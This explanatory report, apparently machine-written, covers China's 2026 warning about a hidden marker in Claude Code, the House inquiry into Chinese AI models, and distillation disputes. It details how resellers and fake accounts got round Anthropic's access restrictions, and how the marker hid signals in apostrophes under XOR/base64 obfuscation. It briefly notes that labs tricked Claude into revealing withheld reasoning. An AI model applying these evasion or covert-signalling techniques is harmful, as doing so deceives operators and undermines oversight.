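# China's warning about Claude Code and the US House inquiry into Chinese AI models

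## What happened in July 2026 and the terms needed to follow it

On 8 July 2026 a Chinese government platform, the National Vulnerability Database (NVDB), published a warning about Claude Code, a programming tool from the American AI company Anthropic. According to the NVDB, some versions contained a "security backdoor" that could send information about users to a remote server without their consent. The same week, the American broadcaster CNBC reported that two committees of the US House of Representatives were investigating American companies that build on cheap Chinese AI models. *China and the US now warn against each other's AI* (Constantin, 2026) treated the two events as mirror images.

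China's warning and the House inquiry were both milder than the headlines. The Chinese text, reproduced in Wallstreetcn's *工信部：防范AI编程工具Claude Code安全后门隐患*, recommends (建议) that users of versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196 either uninstall Claude Code or upgrade to a version without the code in question. Constantin's article opens by saying that China had told companies to drop Claude Code, but a company could follow the advice by upgrading and keep the tool. The House inquiry was ten weeks old by then. The two chairmen had announced it on 29 April in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026).

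Anthropic blocks people and companies in China from using its products, so Claude Code officially had no users there when China issued its warning. CBS News' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool* notes that people there can still gain access through a VPN (a service that disguises where a connection comes from) or third-party proxy services. Tracing what happens when someone uses the tool shows why these intermediaries matter.

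### A coding agent and the path of one request

A chatbot returns text, and the user decides what to do with it. Claude Code is a coding agent, so it also opens and changes files on the user's computer, runs commands and reads the results. The AI model that works out what to do next runs on servers elsewhere. The agent is a much smaller program that carries messages between the computer and those servers.

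Suppose a developer at a bank types: "The login test fails. Find out why and fix it."

1. The agent puts together a request. At the top goes the system prompt, the text that a program sends to a model ahead of the user's own words. It holds standing instructions and small facts such as today's date, and the developer does not normally see it. Below it come the developer's sentence and whatever file contents the agent has already gathered.
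2. The agent sends the request to an endpoint, the network address that takes in requests for the model. Normally this is Anthropic's own. The developer or the bank can instead set a custom endpoint, for example a company gateway that keeps track of what employees send, or a reseller that sells access to Claude. The gateway or reseller then passes the request on.
3. The model processes the whole request and produces a reply. At this stage the reply is probably an instruction to open the file with the login code and run the test again.
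4. The reply comes back along the same path. The agent carries out the instruction on the developer's machine, adds the output to a new request and sends that. The loop goes on until the model returns a finished fix.

By then a fair amount of code has left the bank. In an April 2026 letter to Anysphere, the company behind the rival coding tool Cursor, the House Committee on Homeland Security and House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) wrote that such a tool may take in the code being written, surrounding project files, the conversation so far and indexed parts of the wider codebase. Depending on the job, that can include trade secrets or the code that controls who may log in. Encryption protects this data as it travels between servers but not on the servers that process it, so a reseller that handles the bank's requests can read them in full.

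Telemetry is a separate stream of data that a program reports to its maker about its own use, such as the version number, a crash report or a count of how often people use a feature. In the bank's case, it might record that the agent ran for twelve minutes and crashed once, which requires none of the login code. Software makers normally document their telemetry, and many let users switch it off. The hidden marker behind the Chinese warning did not use telemetry. *工信部发布风险提示* (2026), a report on the warning by the Chinese technology site CNMO, describes how Claude Code recorded facts about the user's time zone and endpoint in the system prompt itself, through tiny changes to the punctuation around the date.

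### Open weights, and who sees the data

The House inquiry concerns models that anyone can download. A model consists largely of its weights, often many billions of numbers that are adjusted during training and determine the model's output for a given input. Anthropic does not publish Claude's weights, so users have to send requests to a server that someone else controls. The developer of an open-weight model puts the weights online. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* explains that users can then run the model on their own computers, study it and modify it. People often call such models "open source", but in the strict sense an open-source model also comes with more, including information about its training data. Someone who has only the weights can run and retrain the model but cannot check what it learned from.

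*Two Loops*, a staff paper of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (Luong, 2026), reports that most Chinese laboratories publish their weights and source code. Luong counted more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen, the model family of the Chinese technology group Alibaba, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. A derivative is a model made by adapting another. Whoever adapts the model can rename it and build it into a product without mentioning where it came from. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026), in the November report on the inquiry, gives this as one reason Chinese models are harder to trace than Chinese telecoms equipment.

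What a Chinese developer learns about its users, such as an American firm that wants to summarise customer complaints, depends on how they run the model.

The easiest option is to use the developer's own app or its API (application programming interface, the channel through which other programs send requests). Every complaint then goes to the Chinese company, which can read it and may store it. The strongest warnings about data apply to this arrangement. In April 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party called the website and app of the Chinese company DeepSeek a "direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering", as CyberScoop reported. When the 2026 inquiry opened, the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, said in the committee's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026) that Chinese AI companies are beholden to Chinese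 law and could turn over the data they collect if their government asked.

The firm could also go to an American cloud host. Because the weights are public, the host can download them, run the model on its own servers and sell access. The complaints then go to the host, and the Chinese developer receives nothing unless somebody passes it on. The contract determines what the host may do with them, which is why the committees' letter to Anysphere asked for every agreement with a hosting provider and for any clause that lets the provider log customers' code, keep it or train on it. Airbnb seems to use this arrangement. It runs customised Qwen models on a US-based provider's infrastructure, according to an account of the November report in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). If that is right, Moolenaar's remark about handing over data, which named Airbnb,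 does not describe Airbnb's setup very well.

Self-hosting means that the firm runs the model itself, on its own or rented computers. The requests stay with the firm, although on rented machines it still has to trust whoever operates the hardware. The firm also needs the hardware and people who can keep the system running. If it gives the model tools that reach the internet, data can still leave through them.

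| Way of using the model | Who runs it | Who can see the requests |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own app or API | The Chinese developer | The Chinese developer |
| American cloud host | The host | The host, within the limits of its contract |
| Self-hosting | The firm | The firm, and possibly the owner of rented machines |

The choice of host determines where user data goes but does not change the model's behaviour. If training has given a model a political slant or a tendency to write insecure code, downloaded copies will have it too, because it is stored in the weights. The committees addressed the two problems separately in their letter, with one request about the pathways that user data takes and another about tests of the models for backdoors.

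### Distillation

Both governments' complaints also touch on distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. For example, a laboratory that wants its weak model to be good at repairing software might collect 50,000 faulty programs, send each to a strong model, and save the repairs and explanations. It would then train the weak model to produce the same repairs from those programs. If this works, the weak model also gets better at repairing faults it has never seen. The laboratory never obtains the strong model's weights, because it needs only the answers that any paying customer gets.

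Companies routinely distill their own models to get a smaller and cheaper version of a large system. MeriTalk's *Congress Opens Inquiry Into Chinese AI and Data Security Concerns* also mentions this benefit. The chairmen conceded in their April announcement that distillation can be legitimate. They objected to doing it through fraudulent accounts, proxy networks, ways around access restrictions and breaches of the terms of service.

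A laboratory that Anthropic has blocked can buy access through a reseller. Its requests then reach Anthropic mixed with those of ordinary customers, and the two are hard to tell apart. According to CNMO, the head of Claude Code gave unauthorised resale and distillation as the reasons for the hidden marker.

### The NVDB and the two House committees

The NVDB's full Chinese name translates roughly as the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's platform for sharing information on cybersecurity threats and vulnerabilities. The Standard's *China issues backdoor security alert over Anthropic's Claude Code* reported that the platform, which the ministry operates, posted its warning on the messaging service WeChat. The platform only shared information in this case, and its notice names no penalty and sets no deadline for users to comply. But the notice carries the ministry's authority,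 and a cautious Chinese company would probably give more weight to that than to the word "recommend".

The House Committee on Homeland Security is a standing committee, a permanent body that handles legislation in its field. The U.S. House of Representatives' *House Committee on Homeland Security* page lists the committee's jurisdiction as overall homeland security policy and the work of the Department of Homeland Security, including cybersecurity. The committee can amend and approve bills, hold hearings and issue subpoenas (legally binding demands for documents or testimony), according to the online encyclopedia Surf Wiki. A bill it approves must still pass the full House and the Senate and go to the president.

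Its partner, the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, has a narrower job. The House created it in 2023 to investigate and recommend policy, and the founding resolution gave it no power over bills. For its investigations, the committee's *Rules of the Select Committee* for the current Congress give it the authorities of a standing committee and let its chair issue subpoenas without a vote of the members.

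In their opening letter to Anysphere, the chairmen "requested" documents by 13 May and a briefing by 20 May rather than using that power. Neither committee can forbid a company to use a Chinese model, since that would take a law or an action by the executive branch. In the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026), the chairmen said they aimed to build a factual record on which to base federal policy, and acknowledged that American companies have practical reasons to choose these models, including lower cost and more room for customisation.

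### Main events, April to November 2026

- **2 April:** Anthropic releases version 2.1.91 of Claude Code, the first with the hidden marker.
- **23 April:** The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issues a memorandum that accuses Chinese entities of distilling American models on an industrial scale.
- **29 April:** The two House committees announce their inquiry and write to Anysphere and Airbnb.
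- **30 June:** A developer who has taken apart version 2.1.196 describes the marker on the discussion site Reddit.
- **3 July:** Alibaba tells its employees that they may not use Claude Code at work from 10 July.
- **8 July:** The NVDB publishes its notice. CNBC's report on the House inquiry appears in the same week.
- **22 July:** The director of the White House science office states that the Chinese company Moonshot AI may have run a covert platform for distilling American models.
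- **Late July:** The committees extend the inquiry to the delivery company DoorDash.
- **September:** The National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issue a joint advisory, on which the committees later draw.
- **20 November:** The committees publish their report.

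## Anthropic's ban on Chinese users and the dispute over distillation, 2025 to June 2026

Anthropic's consumer terms permit the use of Claude only in countries it supports. China is not one of them, so anyone who uses Claude from there breaks the terms. By September 2025 the company also excluded firms based in Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ.

A Chinese company could get around a country-based ban by registering a subsidiary in Singapore and buying Claude there. On 4 September 2025 Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to organisations controlled through ownership from an unsupported region, wherever they operate. This includes any entity in which companies from such a region own more than 50%, directly or indirectly. A design studio in Dublin would lose access if a Shenzhen company owned 60% of it,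 even if all its staff were Irish. At 40% it would probably keep access, unless the Chinese shareholder controlled it in some other way. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*, the *Financial Times* named ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba among the groups that the change could affect.

Anthropic mainly argued that Chinese law can force companies to share data and cooperate with the intelligence services, and that a subsidiary abroad can hardly refuse. Such a firm might use Claude to build applications that end up with the Chinese military, or to improve its own models, for instance by distillation, and then compete with American companies. This last worry is at least as much about business as about security. It fits the politics of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had publicly called for technological sanctions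 on China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025).

### How people in China used Claude anyway

People in China kept using Claude despite the rules. Some individuals used a VPN, a foreign phone number and a foreign payment card. WIRED reported in June 2026, in *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions*, that this generally works for ChatGPT, but that Anthropic looks harder for such accounts and often suspends them without warning. The payments group Ant gave employees corporate Claude accounts through a network connected to its Singapore entity, according to people whose account is summarised in OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude*. The 2025 ownership rule forbids this kind of arrangement.

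Resale is the route around the ban that matters most for later events. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) described resellers that Chinese developers call "transfer stations" (中转站), which run servers outside China and take payment in yuan. Claude Code users connect to the station as a custom endpoint, so Anthropic sees the station's network address and account, not the customer's.

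The prices are strange. Stations usually charge about one yuan for a dollar's worth of tokens (the fragments of text by which AI companies bill), which is roughly a seventh of the official price, and some go down to a tenth. Qian found several explanations:

- Operators collect free trial credits and discounts, or split one flat-rate subscription among many customers. Some use accounts bought with stolen cards.
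- Some cheat. A customer who pays for the best Claude model may get a cheaper one, possibly a Chinese one, under a false label. Researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center in Germany audited 17 such services. Access sold as Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical test, against about 84% for the official version.
- Operators can keep the logs and sell them. A log from a coding agent contains real programming problems, the model's attempts and often a solution that a person has checked, which makes it good training data.

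In May 2026 Qian treated the sale of logs as an unverified claim by Chinese developers. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), later gave two examples. The Chinese company SenseTime had bought transcripts of conversations with Claude from data vendors, who got them from intermediaries. MiniMax, a Chinese AI laboratory, had set up its own resale service through a shell company. The service sold access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and Anthropic concluded that MiniMax had set it up to gather training data. If so, a programmer who only wanted cheap help with code could end up supplying a Chinese laboratory with Claude's answers.

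No reliable total for this trade seems to exist, but the available evidence suggests a large market. Anthropic stated in February 2026 that one network of resellers ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Qian pointed out that Singapore led the world in use of Claude per head in April 2026. This may partly reflect disguised Chinese traffic, though Singapore is also a rich city with many technology firms. Osawa wrote in *Anthropic's ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders* that Anthropic had quietly flourished in China thanks to startups and large technology companies that got around its rules. WIRED's reporters met academics and engineers at several Chinese companies who preferred Claude to domestic models for writing code.

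In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. According to Qian, the trade adapted by recruiting people in poorer countries to pass the checks in person. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind one platform that supplied Claude to researchers in unsupported countries, but the operator was back within days. Most participants in the trade handle only one or two steps, such as supplying accounts or running a station, so others can replace whoever drops out.

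The Chinese authorities showed little interest in stopping any of this before July. AI services are illegal in China unless they have registered and passed a security assessment. Most transfer stations have not, but Qian found that small ones generally escape punishment.

### The accusations of February and June 2026

OpenAI complained about distillation before Anthropic did. It accused DeepSeek over the R1 model, released in January 2025, and in February 2026 told the House Select Committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around OpenAI's access restrictions, according to Just Security. The Express Tribune (2026) quoted OpenAI's complaint that Chinese companies were trying to "free-ride" on American work.

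On 23 February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had together conducted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed about four fifths of the exchanges to MiniMax and less than 1% to DeepSeek, by far the best known of the three laboratories.

DeepSeek allegedly had Claude write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which gave it worked examples for training another model. It also allegedly had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme, so that the grades could guide a model's training, and write harmless alternatives to politically sensitive questions. Moonshot and MiniMax allegedly sought mostly coding and the use of software tools, and Moonshot also sought data analysis and computer vision. A single request of this kind looks ordinary, like Anthropic's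 example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst. The company became suspicious when tens of thousands of variants arrived from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

To attribute the campaigns, Anthropic compared network addresses, technical data attached to the requests and, in some cases, what other companies saw on their own systems. The data on Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. MiniMax's activity fitted its published product plans, and when Anthropic released a new model mid-campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. These claims are fairly specific, and an accused company could contest each one. But the post contains no logs or account records, so outsiders have to trust Anthropic's matching.

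Anthropic tightened its checks on new accounts and built software to spot these patterns. In the same period and for the same purpose, it added the hidden marker to Claude Code. The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* reported that Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the team, later called the marker an experiment.

Anthropic made its next accusation in a letter of 10 June to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee. It accused operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory of conducting more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. Freifeld (2026) reported the letter for Reuters on 24 June in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. The alleged campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June, and in those six and a half weeks it produced more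 exchanges than the other three combined. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*, Anthropic said in the letter that the campaign followed and defied the White House memorandum on distillation, but by the letter's dates, it began a day before the memorandum.

Alibaba did not comment to the press or respond to the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper. The newspaper's article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), cited Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute. Tian called distillation a widely used technique and the accusation an attempt to kick away the ladder from Chinese competitors. Tian's remarks at the start of the article did not address the fake accounts.

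Anthropic had its own reasons to press the matter in June, as it was preparing to sell shares to the public and cheap imitations of Claude were a risk to its business. The letter asked for penalties on companies that distill without permission, continued export controls on AI chips, and clearer antitrust rules to let American laboratories share information about the campaigns. Two days after the letter's date, the US government restricted Anthropic's newest models for fear that Chinese military intelligence might use them, and Anthropic switched them off worldwide.

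Its September report raised the figures sharply and added new names, including Xiaomi and Zhipu.

| Company | First accusation | Exchanges first alleged | Figure in the September 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot AI | February 2026 | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | over 13 million | no total |
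| Alibaba | June 2026 | over 28.8 million | over 151 million, May to July |

The September report also accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of forwarding some of their own customers' requests to Claude, passing off Claude's replies as their own models' work, and saving exchanges for training. Moonshot allegedly forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. If this is right, the customers' data went to an American company without their knowledge. US security agencies made their own accusations of distillation in an advisory that month.

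### Theft, breach of contract or ordinary practice

Like the House chairmen, Anthropic accepts distillation as a method. Its September report defines illicit distillation as a covert, industrial-scale campaign to extract a model's capabilities and replicate them without authorisation. Anthropic therefore objects to the lack of permission and the fraud used to get access.

Breach of contract is the easiest charge to support, provided that Anthropic has identified the right companies. But the industry has enforced such terms unevenly. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the American open model Olmo 3, recalled in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (2026) that AI companies have long forbidden customers to use outputs to build competing models. Academics worried about these terms in 2022 and 2023, but the worry faded, and no company took action against the smaller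 developers who broke them. A contract also binds only those who agree to it. If SenseTime bought its transcripts from a vendor, it may never have accepted Anthropic's terms for those conversations. The export controls in force in June 2026 also did not cover unauthorised distillation, as Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Fortune*.

"Theft" is harder to defend as a term for distillation as a whole, because distillers take only answers of the kind the company sells, not the model's weights. The word fits some of the alleged conduct much better. According to the September report, resellers used stolen credit cards and access keys, and several laboratories tricked Claude into revealing internal reasoning that Anthropic withholds from customers. Anthropic's own record is also relevant, and Fortune (2026) compared the February accusation with the company's $1.5 billion settlement of a copyright case.

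The Chinese government has relied on the argument that distillation is ordinary practice. After American officials threatened sanctions over Moonshot's Kimi K3 model, released in July, the commerce ministry issued a statement, available in English as CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. The ministry rejected the accusations as baseless and pointed to the very short interval between American and Chinese releases, presumably because it leaves little time for copying. That argument is weak if MiniMax really redirected its traffic to a new model within a day. The ministry also called the American position a double standard, saying that many US companies had distilled Chinese models.

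At least one American laboratory had trained a model on a Chinese model's output. Thinking Machines used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in training its model Inkling, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. Moonshot publishes its weights and Thinking Machines had a legal way to learn from them, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI prohibit the equivalent use of their models. The example therefore counts against the view that learning from a rival's model is wrong in itself, but it doesn't excuse the use of 25,000 fake accounts.

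Much of the dispute comes from conflating distillation with how developers get access to the models they distill. In *The Distillation Panic* (2026), Lambert blamed the phrase "distillation attacks" for this confusion and warned that it was influencing bills and committee work aimed at American firms that build on Chinese models. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues that distillation should be open to developers everywhere but that using fraud to access a proprietary model is unacceptable. That position seems the most defensible, though it doesn't settle whether a company may forbid distillation in its terms.

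Anthropic also argues that a distilled model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, such as those against helping with biological weapons. This argument does not depend on fraud, since it would apply equally to a laboratory that had paid for every answer under its own name.

### How much of Chinese progress it explains

In February Anthropic claimed that these laboratories' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Much of the case for American countermeasures is based on this claim, because if it is true, cutting off access would slow China down considerably.

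Lambert's essay estimated how many tokens the exchanges reported in February would have yielded. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Moonshot and MiniMax would have collected some 150 to 400 billion tokens. Olmo 3 used about 20 billion tokens of comparable data in one stage of its training, so this amount could meaningfully improve a model. At the same rate, the exchanges in the June letter would have given Alibaba roughly 290 to 720 billion tokens. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to matter much. That judgement was reasonable in February, but it would not hold for the September figure of 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks.

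Lambert conceded that volume is a crude measure. Training on a strong model's outputs sometimes makes the student model worse, and finding out which outputs help requires research.

*The Distillation Game*, a paper of May 2026, trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, on worked solutions from commercial Claude, GPT and Gemini models. Before this training, the model got 0.76% right on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Training on questions and bare answers raised its score to 3.43%, while training on worked solutions raised it to between 52% and 55%. On MATH, a harder set, the model scored 11.25% with bare answers and only 12% to 16% with worked solutions. Some of the gain on GSM8K probably came from learning how to set out an answer. Still, the model clearly learned something from the worked steps that it did not get from the answers alone, which helps explain why the laboratories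 sought Claude's reasoning. It is unclear how far this applies to a well-trained model hundreds of times larger.

The returns from distillation may also diminish, because developers now train their best models largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever worked. The attempts have to be the model's own, so another model's outputs cannot replace them. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) adds that imitation degrades badly over long tasks. Suppose a student model has copied a teacher's successful repairs of a program. If it makes a mistake at step 12 that the teacher never made, it faces a situation that its examples do not cover, and it makes further mistakes. This hardly shows on short benchmark questions, so a distilled model can look closer to its teacher than it is.

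*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that data from frontier models gives a new model a very good start in reasoning, but denies that it is the primary driver of Chinese progress. By contrast, Anthropic's September report states that distillation significantly improved coding, reasoning and tool use in the company's own experiments, with fewer exchanges than the Chinese campaigns had collected. The report gives no measurements, so this evidence is hard to weigh.

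Nobody has published a comparison between a Chinese frontier model trained with Claude's outputs and the same model trained without them, which would settle how much distillation helps. From the available evidence, distillation appears to be a real shortcut, probably most useful to a laboratory that is behind in a particular skill. The claim that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on distillation may be true of some models in some skills, but it goes beyond the evidence as an account of Chinese progress in general.

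A complete block might also achieve less than Anthropic hopes. Lambert observed in *How distillation is used today* that open-weight models are now good enough to serve as teachers themselves, so developers have less need of Claude or GPT. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback that would be worse for the independent laboratories than for the big technology groups, which have plenty of their own data.

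## How the hidden marker in Claude Code worked, April to July 2026

Anthropic cannot see who is behind a reseller's requests. But Claude Code runs on the customer's own computer, so it can read the endpoint the customer has set and the computer's time zone. From 2 April 2026, the program encoded a summary of these two facts in an ordinary sentence in the system prompt, which could pass through the reseller to Anthropic.

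The sentence gave the date, for example "Today's date is 2026-06-30." The program could change the apostrophe in "Today's" and the punctuation between the year, month and day. Hiding a message in something that looks ordinary is called steganography. A web developer known as Thereallo published the relevant code from version 2.1.196 in *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests* (2026).

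### The trigger and the checks

Claude Code takes the address of a custom endpoint from a setting named ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL. Changing it is not suspicious. According to Penligent's *Claude Code Backdoor, Hidden Tracker, What the Prompt Steganography Actually Did*, an analysis on a security vendor's blog, Anthropic documents the setting as the way to connect to a company gateway. Resellers' customers change the same setting.

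Each time Claude Code prepared the date line, it did the following:

1. It read the setting. If the setting was empty or held Anthropic's own address, the program wrote the ordinary date line and skipped the rest.
2. Otherwise it took the hostname, the part of an internet address that names the server, and compared it with a list of 147 domain entries. A hostname matched if it was identical to an entry or belonged to a server under that domain.
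3. It searched the hostname for 11 keywords connected with Chinese AI laboratories. A keyword could appear anywhere in the name.
4. It checked whether the computer's time zone was "Asia/Shanghai" or "Asia/Urumqi", the two names that computers use for mainland China.
5. It chose the apostrophe according to the two hostname checks and the date separator according to the time zone, and put the finished sentence into the system prompt.

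The first of the 147 entries is "cn", the ending of China's national internet domain. Under the matching rule in step 2, this entry covered every server whose name ends in ".cn", including those unrelated to AI. The list also contains a ".cn" address of Ant Group, which is redundant because the first entry already covers it. Perhaps someone compiled the list from several sources without removing redundant entries.

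In *Claude Code Is Quietly Fingerprinting China-Linked API Routers*, the software developer Schmalbach (2026) counted the entries and described those after "cn". They include large internet companies such as Baidu, Alibaba, ByteDance and JD, and Chinese cloud services on which anyone can run a server. Further down, the list has services whose names suggest that they sell or route access to Claude, such as "claude-opus", "openclaude" and "anyrouter".

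The keywords were deepseek, moonshot, minimax, xaminim, zhipu, bigmodel, baichuan, stepfun, 01ai, dashscope and volces. Most are names of Chinese AI companies or their services, and "xaminim" is "minimax" backwards. The check looked for these words anywhere in a hostname, so it could match unrelated servers. For example, minimax is also a standard method for programming a computer to play chess, and a hobbyist's server with that word in its hostname would have matched.

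The time-zone check did not look for Hong Kong, Macau or Taipei, which have their own time-zone names. It also read only the computer's time-zone setting, so a Shanghai engineer who travelled to Paris and left the laptop on Chinese time would still have matched.

### The eight possible date lines

The two hostname checks give four possible results, each with its own apostrophe. The time zone doubles that to eight.

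| Hostname matched | Apostrophe (Unicode number) | Other time zones | Shanghai or Urumqi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither list | Ordinary apostrophe (U+0027) | Today's date is 2026-06-30. | Today's date is 2026/06/30. |
| Domain list only | Right single quotation mark (U+2019) | Today’s date is 2026-06-30. | Today’s date is 2026/06/30. |
| Keyword list only | Modifier letter apostrophe (U+02BC) | Todayʼs date is 2026-06-30. | Todayʼs date is 2026/06/30. |
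| Both lists | Modifier letter prime (U+02B9) | Todayʹs date is 2026-06-30. | Todayʹs date is 2026/06/30. |

In many fonts these four characters look almost the same, but Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, assigns each a different one, so a computer stores them differently. Agentpedia's *The Claude Code Hidden-Signal Story, Explained* lists the stored values, which take up one byte for the ordinary apostrophe, three for the quotation mark, and two for each of the other characters. A program on Anthropic's servers could therefore tell them apart at once. A person reading the system prompt was unlikely to notice the difference. Penligent adds that text editors and logging tools sometimes replace one apostrophe with another, which would destroy the evidence.

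The line carried three bits, or three yes-or-no answers, which is enough to distinguish eight cases. But one of the eight possible lines was identical to the ordinary one that a customer on Anthropic's own endpoint sends.

A programmer in Lyon uses Claude Code as installed, with Anthropic's own endpoint. The program stops at step 1 and writes:

> Today's date is 2026-06-30.

A programmer in Shanghai who reaches the same endpoint through a VPN gets the same line, because the time-zone check affects the line only when there is a custom endpoint. The marker therefore missed people who got around Anthropic's ban without an intermediary.

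The second case is a bank in Frankfurt that sends its employees' requests through a gateway under the bank's own German address. This is a custom endpoint, so the checks run. The hostname matches neither list and the clock is on German time, which again gives:

> Today's date is 2026-06-30.

If the bank's Shanghai office used the same gateway, its date line would read "Today's date is 2026/06/30." A customer in Shanghai whose reseller was not on the list would send the same line, so the marker could not distinguish the two.

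In the third case, a programmer in Shanghai has set an endpoint with the hostname "deepseek" followed by ".cn". The ending matches the domain list, "deepseek" matches the keyword list, and the time zone matches too:

> Todayʹs date is 2026/06/30.

Schmalbach got this line by running the extracted function with those settings. With DeepSeek's ".com" address and a computer set to Berlin time, the function returned the modifier letter apostrophe and hyphens, because only the keyword matched.

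The second example concerns who was affected. Thereallo thought that the feature mostly punished normal developers with unusual but legitimate setups. Noqta's *Anthropic's Claude Code Had a Hidden Mechanism Fingerprinting China-Linked Proxy Users* (2026), which the Tunisian web agency credits to an "AI Bot", went further and said that the system reliably caught developers behind corporate gateways, many of them outside China. The published code does not support this. Those developers could reasonably object that the code examined the hostname of every custom endpoint, but it left the line unmarked if a gateway was outside China and matched neither list. The legitimate users it did mark would have included the Chinese offices of foreign companies, and people anywhere who had connected Claude Code to a Chinese company's model instead of Claude.

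### How Anthropic obscured the lists

Anthropic stored the keyword and domain lists under two layers of disguise, so searching the program for the word "deepseek" would not have found the keyword list.

A computer stores each letter as a number: "c" is 99 and "n" is 110. The comma that separates "cn" from the next entry is 44. The first layer combines each number with 91 by an operation called XOR, which writes both numbers in binary and puts a 1 wherever their digits differ:

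| Number | In binary |
|---|---|
| 99 (the letter "c") | 01100011 |
| 91 (the key) | 01011011 |
| 56 (the result) | 00111000 |

In the same way, 110 becomes 53 and 44 becomes 119. The second layer, base64, is a common way of writing numbers with 64 ordinary characters. It turns 56, 53 and 119 into "ODV3", which is how "cn" and its comma appear in the program.

Each time Claude Code needed the lists, it had to decode them by reversing the base64 step and applying XOR with 91 again. Applying the same XOR twice restores the original number, so 56 becomes 99, which stands for "c".

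Programmers call this kind of disguise obfuscation, though some reports called it encryption. Encryption protects a text only as long as the key stays secret. Base64 has no key, and the number 91 was in the same program as the lists, along with the instructions for using it, so every customer had a copy. Even without the number, someone could have tried all 256 possible values in less than a second. Obfuscation keeps words from turning up in a text search, but it gave Thereallo and Schmalbach little trouble once they had found the function.

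The short, meaningless function names in the program are not evidence that Anthropic wanted to hide anything. Developers routinely shrink JavaScript before they release it, which replaces readable names with short ones.

### What the code left alone

The function had two inputs, the custom endpoint and the time zone. Schmalbach found that it did not look up the computer's public network address, examine its network connections, or check whether a VPN was running. The marker gave Claude Code no new capabilities, and Penligent found no sign that the marker uploaded files, stole passwords or let anyone run commands on the computer.

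The program used the hostname to choose an apostrophe but did not write the hostname into the date line. Anthropic could have learned from the date line alone that an endpoint was on the domain list, but not whether it belonged to Baidu or to a small reseller. The line also did not identify a particular computer.

In the code that Thereallo published, the part of the program that adds the date to the system prompt also adds the user's e-mail address in plain text, if the program knows it. Anthropic could therefore in principle have linked the category to an account or a person, but whether it did so is unknown.

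Anthropic documents a setting that turns off telemetry, but using it probably did not disable the marker. Penligent left that question open. None of the functions in Thereallo's analysis reads the setting, although code elsewhere in the program might.

### What reached Anthropic

The marked request went first to the custom endpoint, so whether the marker reached Anthropic depended on what the endpoint's operator did with the request. A reseller that forwarded the whole request to Claude also forwarded the marker. An intermediary that rewrote the system prompt may have removed it. If a Chinese company ran the endpoint and answered with its own model, that company would have had the marked sentence and Anthropic should have received nothing.

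A request addressed to DeepSeek would ordinarily not reach Anthropic, but the keywords make sense if a laboratory runs its own relay that records its employees' exchanges and forwards the requests to Claude. They would also have helped if, as Anthropic later alleged, DeepSeek and Moonshot secretly sent some of their customers' requests to Claude. Any such customer request made through Claude Code before July, and forwarded with its system prompt intact, would have carried an apostrophe that pointed to the laboratory.

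Schmalbach ran the function locally with chosen settings and did not capture any live traffic, so the lines in that analysis show what Claude Code would write but not what arrived at Anthropic. Thereallo also worked from the code. The setting was empty on Thereallo's computer, so the program would have written the ordinary line there. Thereallo says only that Anthropic "probably" read the marker on its servers.

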